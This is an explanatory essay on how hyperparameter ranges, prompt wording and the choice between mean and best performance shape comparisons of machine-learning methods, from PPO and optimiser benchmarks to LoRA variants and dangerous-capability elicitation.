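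Adkins and colleagues turn the difference between separate tuning and one shared setting into a measure of sensitivity. Let $s_e(\lambda)$ be the score of configuration $\lambda$ on task $e$, rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores on that task. With $K$ tasks, an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e}\max_{\lambda}s_e(\lambda)-\max_{\lambda}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e}s_e(\lambda).$$

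The first term is the average score when each task has its own best configuration, and the second is the average score of the best single configuration. A made-up algorithm with three configurations and two tasks shows the calculation:

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Tuning for each task gives an average score of 0.95, and the best single configuration gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25. A second method that scores 0.8 on both tasks under every configuration has a sensitivity of zero. It scores 0.15 lower than the first method when researchers tune for each task, but 0.1 higher when they have to use one configuration for both.

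Low sensitivity doesn't mean an algorithm is good or that a random setting will work. Sensitivity is zero for an algorithm that always fails, and also for one with a single excellent configuration that suits every task. Measured sensitivity also depends on the tasks, the rescaling and how finely researchers search the range. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks.

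They applied the measure to PPO and six of its rescaling variants, testing 625 configurations on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each combination. Some of these changes were supposed to make PPO easier to tune. None clearly raised the tuned score while also lowering sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice) raised both the tuned score and sensitivity.

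For two of these variants, sensitivity rose more than the tuned score did. The score with one shared setting equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so by these estimates both variants beat plain PPO when tuned separately for each robot but score below it when all five robots share one setting. The third variant gained more in tuned score than in sensitivity, so it beats plain PPO either way. Adkins and colleagues left out configurations that failed to converge in more than 10% of runs and averaged only the successful runs of the others, so the scores don't fully reflect the risk of failure.

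The ranking of methods can also depend on how many hyperparameters researchers tune. Adkins and colleagues tuned some of PPO's four hyperparameters for each task and fixed the rest at the values that worked best across tasks. They counted how many they had to tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Whether one variant ranked above plain PPO depended on how many they tuned.

A shared setting also reversed the order of Muon and NAdamW in the optimiser experiments by Kasimbeg and colleagues.

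Settings chosen on a few tasks may not suit others. When Patterson and colleagues chose settings on two of their six tasks and tested them on all six, the algorithms' ranking varied widely, even with 100 runs per configuration. Omi and colleagues had more success with settings drawn from many datasets. They took the top 10% of trials on each dataset and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter, or the most common value for choices such as the type of policy. They then tested these defaults on 25 held-out datasets.

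Across six algorithms, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults thus gave about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new dataset. Omi and colleagues recommend them as a starting point but still advise tuning when an accurate comparison matters.

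## Who chooses the range, and how much that decides

One lucky configuration affects the mean less than it affects the best score, but the mean also depends on the range and the search distribution, and a person has to choose both.

Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes has one hyperparameter, the learning rate. Its accuracy is 90% for learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and 50%, no better than guessing, at every other rate. The table shows what three researchers would report if each drew learning rates at random in a different way:

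| Range | Scale for even draws | Share of draws that work | Mean | Expected best of 5 | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 1 | logarithmic | 40% | 66% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.00001 to 1 | linear | 1% | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| 0.0001 to 0.1 | logarithmic | 67% | 77% | 90% | 90% |

Sampling on a logarithmic scale makes every tenfold step equally likely. The wide range covers five such steps and the method works in two of them, so the mean is $0.4\times 90+0.6\times 50=66$. On a linear scale, about 90% of the draws lie between 0.1 and 1, where the method fails. The narrower range covers three steps, including the two where the method works.

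The method is the same in every row. A rival that scores 70% at every learning rate would have a higher mean than the method in the first two rows and a lower one in the third. More runs wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because they would only estimate 66% or 77% more precisely.

The right scale is less obvious for some hyperparameters than for learning rates, which few researchers would draw on a linear scale. Momentum, which sets how much of its earlier steps an optimiser carries forward, usually lies between 0 and 1. If a researcher draws it evenly from 0 to 0.999, about 10% of the draws are above 0.9. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* instead draws one minus the momentum on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, which puts two-thirds of the draws above 0.9.

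### The best score depends on the range too

With enough trials, the expected best score in the example approaches 90% in every row, so the best score is less sensitive than the mean to useless settings. But it is just as sensitive as the mean to leaving out good settings. If the range ran from 0.02 to 1, the best score would be 50% no matter how long the search.

Useless settings also matter at realistic budgets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* compares two ranges for AdamW, one entirely inside the other:

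- The narrow range has learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decay from 0.02 to 0.5.
- The broad range has learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02 and weight decay from 0.000005 to 2, and also varies the momentum.

Both the narrow and the broad range look reasonable in advance. In simulated searches of 20 trials, the narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks. The median error of the image classifier ViT, for instance, was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. Only about a tenth of the draws from the broad range have a learning rate and a weight decay inside the narrow one, so a 20-trial search of the broad range would try about two such settings. A researcher could therefore weaken a baseline by giving it a broad range and still truthfully report that every method had 20 trials.

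The results of comparing Adam with SGD also depended on the search range. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reproduced SGD's advantage by tuning only the initial learning rate. When the search also covered momentum and epsilon, all four optimisers in the comparison had nearly identical test errors.

### Opposite conclusions about the same two methods

In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this problem hyperparameter deception. They similarly eliminated SGD's advantage on CIFAR-10 by tuning Adam's epsilon as well as its learning rate. Confidence intervals did not show that the result depended on the choice of search, because they measured only the noise within each search.

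In an earlier version of the paper, Cooper, Lu and De Sa (2021) changed which of two kinds of momentum, Nesterov or heavy ball, performed better just by spacing the grid of learning rates differently. They tested both in a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits. Nesterov did better when each learning rate was twice the one before, and heavy ball did better when each was ten times the one before.

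Cooper and colleagues argue that ordinary statistics can't handle this uncertainty, since researchers don't draw their ranges from any known distribution. They use modal logic, which deals with what is possible, and imagine a demon who wants to mislead a reader. The demon can run searches with any allowed range and seed, delete unwanted results, and show the reader the rest. Let $p$ be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam", and let $Bp$ mean that the reader concludes $p$. The symbol $\Diamond_t$ means that the demon has a strategy certain to bring something about, in an average time of at most $t$. The reader is safe from deception if

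$$\neg\big(\Diamond_t Bp\ \wedge\ \Diamond_t B\neg p\big),$$

that is, if the demon can't produce both the claim and its opposite.

A sceptical reader, $B_*$, can guarantee this by accepting $p$ only when an ordinary reader would accept it and the demon could not have led that ordinary reader to the opposite conclusion:

$$B_*p\equiv Bp\wedge\neg\Diamond_t B\neg p.$$

The proof is by contradiction. If the demon can make the sceptical reader accept $p$, then by definition it can't make the ordinary reader accept $\neg p$. But if it could also make the sceptical reader accept $\neg p$, the ordinary reader would accept $\neg p$ too.

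This rule is hard to apply, because the reader would have to know everything the demon could do. Cooper and colleagues therefore prove that a more practical defence works for random search. The researcher runs $KR$ trials, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The demon then has to be lucky in all the groups at once. The defence holds if

$$R\ge\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

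where $\gamma$ limits how much the allowed search distributions can differ. No configuration may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one of them as under another.

The number of trials the defence needs grows only with the square root of the demon's time, but the exponential term can make that number large. Suppose we measure time in trials, the demon has time for 1,000, each group has 10, and probabilities can differ by a factor of two. The researcher then needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon has time for.

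A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't cover most real disputes about ranges. If one range includes a learning rate that another leaves out, the ratio of probabilities is infinite and no number of trials is enough. This applies to the two ranges in the learning-rate example and to the choice between tuning epsilon and leaving it at its default. The defence protects against lucky searches and moderate changes of distribution within an agreed range, but researchers still have to agree on the range.

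Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version of the defence on Adam. They moved the range for epsilon upwards until Adam began to do worse, settled on $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$, and ran 200 trials for each optimiser. They then drew 10,000 small samples of the results and recorded the majority verdict of each. SGD failed to beat Adam in 79% of the samples, and heavy ball failed in 83%. The conclusion therefore depends on how much agreement a reader chooses to require, as well as on the range. At 75%, the reader would conclude that neither optimiser beats Adam. At 80%, the reader would conclude this only for heavy ball, and at 90%, for neither.

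A wide enough range for epsilon also makes it unclear what counts as Adam. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus epsilon. When epsilon is as large as $10^{10}$, the estimate hardly matters and Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum, so it is unsurprising that the two perform equally well.

### Fixing the range in advance or borrowing it

Committing to a range before seeing any results stops researchers from trying several ranges and reporting the most flattering one. But an honest researcher could have chosen any of the three ranges in the learning-rate table in advance. Committing early also doesn't remove the advantage of the method a researcher knows best.

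A range fixed in advance can also miss the best settings. Cooper and colleagues recommend extending it until performance starts to degrade, which requires looking at results. Researchers could do this in pilot runs on other data and then fix the range for the main experiment. They can also check afterwards whether the best configurations cluster near the edges of the range, as *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* does.

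Another option is to use ranges that others have published. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, suggest this as one way to find a range that includes the existing defaults and is wide enough to contain the best settings. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a comparison of methods that predict the time until an event such as death, bases its grids on the papers that introduced the methods. This gives the people running the benchmark less freedom to favour one method. But the methods' inventors often chose those grids to find one good configuration, and a new method has no established range to use.

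The mean over a realistic range can still be misleading if users don't treat all settings in the range alike. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that random search overstates the importance of hyperparameter sensitivity, because people stop bad runs early. It simulates this behavior with Hyperband and reports that Hyperband is closer to human tuning than random search is.

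In the learning-rate example, a user who draws from the wide logarithmic range should expect 1.5 failed runs before a good one, compared with 0.5 for the narrower range. If the user can recognise a failure after a tenth of the training time, the expected waste falls to 0.15 and 0.05 of a full run. The choice of range then hardly matters to that user, although the means still differ by 11 points. Early stopping doesn't help when a bad setting looks fine until the end of training.

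### Reporting several ranges and publishing every run

A researcher who reports all three means from the learning-rate example (50%, 66% and 77%) at least shows readers that the comparison with the 70% rival depends on the range. If one method has the higher mean over every range a reasonable user might choose, researchers don't need to agree on a single range.

This doesn't require separate experiments. After a random search over a wide range, anyone with the individual scores can calculate the mean over a narrower range by dropping the runs outside it. For a different search distribution $q'$, they can reweight the runs:

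$$\hat M'=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{q'(\lambda_i)}{q(\lambda_i)},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of configuration $\lambda_i$ and $q$ is the distribution that the researcher used.

Reweighting works best when the new distribution is similar to the one the draws came from. Of 100 logarithmic draws from 0.00001 to 1, about 60 would fall between 0.0001 and 0.1, enough for a useful estimate of the mean over that narrower range. To estimate the mean on a linear scale, the reader would rely mostly on the 20 or so draws above 0.1, and the estimate from all 100 would be only about as precise as one from 17 draws made on a linear scale.

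Omi and colleagues released every policy they trained, with its score and hyperparameters. They also checked one of their conclusions by removing the 10% and then the 25% of runs nearest the edges of the ranges. The most influential hyperparameter stayed the same for every algorithm. Other researchers can run similar checks without training anything, but they can't simply reweight these runs to estimate mean performance, because part of the search was adaptive.

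Publishing every run is probably the best of these remedies for an ordinary paper, since readers with different needs can choose their own ranges. But they still can't learn anything about settings the researchers never tried.

### Comparable ranges for different methods

Two methods may not have the same hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it. Suppose 80% of each hyperparameter's range works, and a run succeeds only if every hyperparameter has a working value. A random configuration would then work 2.8% of the time with 16 hyperparameters and 0.4% of the time with 25. The inventor of the method with 25 could raise its mean performance by fixing nine of them at good values. That would be a real improvement only if those values also suit other people's problems, not just the benchmark.

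Using the same range for both methods isn't necessarily fair either. A learning rate of 0.1 is ordinary for SGD but usually far too high for Adam. Eimer and colleagues recommend making the same tuning decisions for every method, including baselines, and justifying any exceptions. Researchers could construct every range by the same rule, but the choice of rule can still affect the comparison.

The classifier from the earlier example reaches 90% over two tenfold steps of the learning rate. A more sensitive one might reach the same 90% over only a fifth of a step. If each range stops where performance starts to fall, both methods have a mean of about 90%. If each range extends one tenfold step further in both directions, the means are 70% and 54%. Means computed under the first rule therefore don't show the difference in sensitivity that they are supposed to reveal, so Cooper and colleagues'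 advice to extend a range until performance degrades is more useful for comparing best scores than for comparing means.

Jordan and colleagues compared 11 reinforcement learning algorithms by their average performance over hyperparameter ranges that they had to set themselves. They found that all the algorithms did nearly as well as possible at good settings and differed mainly in how often they did well or failed. The ranking therefore depended heavily on how many bad settings the chosen ranges contained.

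Two algorithms that set their own learning rates took the top two places, with scores of 0.46 and 0.44, while no other algorithm scored above 0.16. PPO came last with 0.05, although its rank could have been anywhere from third to eleventh given the confidence intervals. Jordan and colleagues limit their claims to the algorithms as they defined them, and PPO might have done much better with different ranges.

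### Making methods supply their own settings

The inventors of a method could be responsible for choosing its range. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* credits this idea to *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, which calls for every new optimiser to come with a search distribution that doesn't depend on the task. A mean over that distribution would measure how well the inventors' advice works.

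AlgoPerf already makes entrants supply their own settings. In the tuned track, they can submit a list of five configurations instead of a range, as *Accelerating Neural Network Training* notes. In the self-tuning track, they submit one configuration for all nine tasks and get 1.5 times as long to train, under the current rules described by Kasimbeg and colleagues. An entrant who chooses a careless range harms only their own score, but in an ordinary paper the inventor of the new method usually chooses the baseline's range too.

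An optimiser's inventors don't always supply good settings. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) used eight AlgoPerf tasks to test optimisers that choose their own learning rate during training. With the default settings from the inventors' published code, only one optimiser reached the target quality on any task, and it did so on only one task. The Prodigy optimiser scored 0.57 for translation quality, against a target of 30.85.

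This test was somewhat harsh, because it left out the learning-rate schedules that the inventors of several of the optimisers recommend. To give the methods a better chance, the researchers looked for improved defaults:

1. They drew 200 random configurations and ran each one on all eight tasks.
2. They kept the three with the best combined results and reran them with five seeds.
3. They chose the one with the highest AlgoPerf score, which rewards reaching many targets quickly.

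They did this for training schedules of three lengths, which took at least 4,800 training runs per optimiser. AdamW and NadamW went through the same procedure, with the learning rate as an extra hyperparameter to search. Prodigy and Mechanic were the only optimisers without a learning rate that did well enough in the initial search to complete the procedure.

| Optimiser | AlgoPerf score | Targets reached, out of 8 |
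|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.498 | 4 |
| NadamW | 0.480 | 5 |
| Prodigy | 0.477 | 5 |
| Mechanic | 0.469 | 4 |

Prodigy's translation score rose to between 28.8 and 30.1, depending on the schedule. Its score with the original defaults was a poor measure of how good the optimiser was, though it did show what a user who relied on those defaults would get.

The four final scores are too close to establish a ranking. The nine AdamW configurations that reached the last step scored between 0 and 0.498, and the second best scored only 0.276. A gap of 0.03 between two optimisers could easily be due to which configurations the search happened to draw. The researchers also chose the defaults on the same eight tasks they used for the final scores, so selection bias probably inflates all four scores. The settings weren't completely automatic, because the schedule length still depended on a time limit set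 for each task.

Schedule-Free Adam, which won the self-tuning track of the first AlgoPerf competition, did much better, reaching seven of the eight targets with fixed settings. When the researchers recalculated the scores to include Schedule-Free Adam, it scored about 0.86, compared with 0.48 for AdamW. The gap is large, though the comparison is approximate because the runs used different hardware.

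A fair comparison of defaults would put the same effort into choosing each method's defaults on one set of tasks, then score those defaults on other tasks. Omi and colleagues tested their defaults on held-out datasets in this way, but compared them only with the software library's defaults and full tuning. Users who could tune give up some performance by relying on even well-chosen defaults. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* reports an experiment with 100 configurations for each of four conventional optimisers. Every configuration did at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best configuration for that task.

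## Typical or greatest performance in models trained once

Most of the comparisons so far involved training a method hundreds or thousands of times. Developers can't do that with their largest language models. They first pretrain a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then adjust it in shorter rounds of training. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, according to Wen and colleagues. A developer may pretrain a model at full size only once, with one configuration, one dataset and one seed.

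### What can still vary

After pretraining, evaluators can still change several things:

- the test items
- the prompt, which is the text that tells the model what to do
- sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words
- the amount of computation the model may spend on an answer
- the settings for fine-tuning, if they can train the model further.

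None of these repeats the pretraining run. Bouthillier and colleagues remark that when a model is simply given, the test data are the only data that can vary.

Suppose two laboratories each pretrain one model, one with method A and the other with method B. If each method's true score varies across repeated pretraining runs with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the gap between these two models varies around the average gap between the methods with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, or 1.4 points when $\tau$ is 1 point. Adding prompts or test items does not reduce this variation, and one run of each method is not enough to estimate $\tau$.

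When a large model is trained only once, evaluators can measure precisely how well that model does, but they can't show that its training method is better on average, less sensitive to the learning rate or easier to tune. Researchers can study those questions on smaller models, but then they have to assume that the results carry over to the larger one.

### Averaging over prompts

Evaluators can treat the prompt much like a hyperparameter. Let $s(i)$ be a model's score on a task with prompt $i$, and let $I$ be a set of prompts that all ask for the same thing. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, defined

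$$\mathrm{AvgP}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}s(i),\qquad \mathrm{MaxP}=\max_{i\in I}s(i).$$

Average performance across prompts corresponds to the mean over a hyperparameter range, with every prompt equally likely, and maximum performance corresponds to the result of the best configuration. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum to developers who will place every user's input inside one fixed prompt, and the average to companies presenting a new model for many uses.

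The study by Mizrahi and colleagues covered 20 models, all now old, and 39 tasks. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B came first with their best prompts, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the prompts. The researchers scored each prompt on 100 items, so some of the gap between the best and average scores is selection bias. Falcon's gap was 57 points. If about 240 prompts were equally good and their errors independent, luck would put the best prompt about 11 points above an average of 17%.

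Averaging over prompts takes much less computation than averaging over hyperparameters because it requires no training, and it may not require more answers from the model. Suppose a model averages 80% across prompts, and its score varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points. If an evaluator uses one randomly drawn prompt for 500 items, the estimate of the average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Drawing a new prompt for every item lowers this to about 1.8 points. Mizrahi and colleagues used this approach for OpenAI's models, repeating it 20 times.

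Estimating the maximum takes more work because an evaluator has to score each promising prompt on many items. For the same models, Mizrahi and colleagues tested every prompt on 10 items, then the best 100 prompts on another 10, and then the best 10 on the rest.

There is also a stronger case for reporting the average over prompt wordings than over hyperparameters. An engineer who chooses a bad learning rate can usually tell from the validation score. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has no validation data and may never learn that another wording would have produced a better answer.

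### How much prompts change scores and rankings

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They made typos, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, or had a language model paraphrase the question. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst versions within each category, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

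| Model | Typos and other word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 16.6 | 3.2 |

Typos lowered every model's performance, while paraphrases made little difference to most models. An average over prompts would therefore depend heavily on how many contain typos or stray quotation marks. Choosing that mix poses the same problem as choosing a hyperparameter range, and nobody has measured how often each kind of alteration appears in prompts from a given model's users.

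A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes may be small, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap in any one pair changes the ranking. If pairs swapped independently, a chance of about 6% for each would produce the same figure. Some alterations changed the order much more. With no worked examples in the prompt, padding with quotation marks or newlines gave a rank correlation with the original order of only 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.94 when one pair of adjacent models swaps places.

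Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers are correct into a part due to differences between items and a part due to changes within the same item:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the item and $P$ is the prompt version. The second part made up roughly half the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. It includes some randomness from sampling because each prompt version was run only once.

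This doesn't mean that half the uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from the prompt, because changes on individual items can cancel in the total. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly under every prompt, all the variance would be within items, but the total score would vary between prompts by only about 1.6 points. The gaps in the table are more informative for comparing models on a whole benchmark.

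Prompts also matter less when the models' scores are far apart. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compares 15 models under several prompts. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Individual models still moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close. Such a benchmark can reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the models in the middle.

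Rankings are easier to manipulate when models perform similarly. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. Choosing the prompts selectively could put any of the six first, including models that came last with the default prompts.

Giving every model the same prompt can favour some models over others, just as giving every optimiser the same learning rate can favour some optimisers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the best prompts for different models agreed on only about 30% of datasets. Tuning the prompt for each model avoids this bias but introduces noise from the search. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that when several prompts perform similarly, small fluctuations can change which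 one looks best.

When a second language model grades the answers, its prompt can also affect how models rank. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions changed 43.3% of the ranking positions of four models on a question-answering task, but none on a dialogue task. Each sample had only 100 items, so models with similar scores could easily swap places.

### Tuned baselines in pretraining

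To compare training methods fairly, researchers have to use models small enough to train many times. In a study of optimisers by Wen and colleagues, a well-tuned AdamW removed much of the advantage claimed for its rivals. The study also shows how far researchers can extrapolate from small models to larger ones.

The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Each was trained on one to eight times the usual amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For AdamW, the search covered the learning rate, its warmup period, weight decay, batch size, a limit on the size of gradients and three internal constants. In one example with the smallest model, tuning lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263, mostly through a longer warmup and smaller batches.

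To choose settings for the largest size, Wen and colleagues took the best settings from 12 combinations of model size and data, and fitted a curve for each hyperparameter $h$ that needed to change with scale:

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data and the other four letters are fitted constants. They checked the prediction with one full search for AdamW at the larger size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. This is good evidence for AdamW at that size, but they did not run the same check for its rivals.

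Muon's speedup over AdamW had shrunk to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and a further extrapolation predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Semenov and colleagues, also in 2025, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, whereas Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000. Each ranking may be right for hardware suited to the batch sizes used.

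A later change to Muon restored much of the lost speed. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, held the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training instead of controlling it through weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed an estimated 20–30% more data to match the modified Muon, compared with about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) is also more favourable to this family of optimisers, provided researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size.

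Wen and colleagues compared one run of the modified Muon with one run of AdamW at 8 billion parameters, choosing the settings for both by hand. Muon's final loss was 0.04 lower. Tuning alone lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035 in the small example, so better settings for AdamW might remove much of the difference. The two runs show that the modified Muon can work at that size, but they are weak evidence about how large its advantage is.

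### Tuned baselines in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat many times on one pretrained model. The standard low-cost method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them:

$$W' = W+\gamma BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, so training adjusts $(m+n)r$ numbers instead of $mn$. The rank $r$ is a hyperparameter, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor.

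Researchers have published many variants of LoRA and claimed large improvements. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 of these papers and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Lee and colleagues tuned LoRA and up to nine variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over ranges wide enough to include every method's best value. For some models they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. With the learning rate tuned, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other on mathematics problems with the smallest model. The main comparisons on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models included only four of the variants, and the largest gap was 1.81 points.

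Their published scores also make it possible to calculate a mean over learning rates. The table uses Gemma 3 1B on mathematics problems, with a batch size of 64, a rank of 128 and 12 learning rates from 0.000011 to 0.0063. All the numbers are percentages correct:

| Method | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.0011 | Mean of all 12 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.1 | 19.8 | 12.3 | 20.5 |
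| DoRA | 9.2 | 19.9 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Init[AB] | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.6 | 21.0 |
| MiLoRA | 11.3 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| PiSSA | 13.7 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 20.7 |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.6 points at a learning rate of 0.00002 and loses by 4.3 points at 0.0011, so a paper that used only one learning rate could report either result. The best scores differ by less than a point, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. Each best score is also slightly inflated because it was chosen as the highest of 12 test scores.

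PiSSA also has the highest mean, but this depends on the range. Over the lower six learning rates it averages 16.4 against LoRA's 12.2, and over the upper six it averages 11.8 against 12.5. PiSSA mainly works better at lower learning rates, which gives someone who can run a dozen short trials little reason to choose one method over the other.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Plain LoRA's average score rose from 54.22 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 90.75 at 0.0005, and the advantages of several variants faded as LoRA approached its peak. Some real differences may remain. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks and led by 0.33 at the highest rank. They also mention LoRA-One, which they did not test but whose inventors reported a lead of about 2% after thoroughly tuning the learning rate.

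### When the maximum is the right quantity

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. An attacker will keep the prompt that works, so an average over weak prompts would understate the danger. Evaluators therefore try to get the best performance they can from the model, a practice called capability elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities. Its techniques include better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

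OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing models with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), wants evaluators to match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop.

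The greatest performance, like the best score from hyperparameter tuning, is therefore meaningful only when reported with the effort spent to reach it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of performance against compute. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. More compute did not always help. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

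Repeated attempts show how the maximum, the mean and the minimum come apart. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ and every time with probability $p^k$:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
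| 95% | almost 100% | 60% |

A model with a 5% success rate would be useless as an assistant but could still be dangerous. A 95% rate may be too low for a business that needs ten correct results in a row. The formulas apply to one task at a time, so a benchmark average isn't enough to calculate either column. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others averages 50%, and further attempts won't raise that.

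The middle column matters most when an attacker can recognise success. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack on a computer worked, and can try again if it didn't. When instructions are expensive or dangerous to test, one correct answer among ten may be of little use, and the success rate of a single attempt better reflects the risk.

A single success is still useful as a warning. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, for about $1,000. They point out that such a demonstration shows what an agent can do but not how often it will do it, and that so few runs can't cleanly rank agents.

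*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The worst case is the model's highest score in a test for a dangerous capability, but its lowest in a test of a medical assistant.

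Searching for the highest score reintroduces selection bias. The Network recommends tuning prompts and other settings on one set of items and reporting the score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With a benchmark of 100 items, about 25 would remain for the final score, giving a standard error of 10 percentage points for a model near 50%. The estimate is unbiased but too imprecise to show that a model is safely below a threshold, so evaluators may need to add items to a small benchmark before they put more effort into elicitation.

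The lowest of many noisy scores is also partly luck, and it tends to fall as evaluators add prompts. Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Cao and colleagues (2024) that performance on the worst prompt is more informative than the average because it gives a lower bound on the performance users will get. For a claim about reliability, though, a low percentile, such as the 5th, over a stated set of realistic prompts is easier to estimate and compare than the lowest score.
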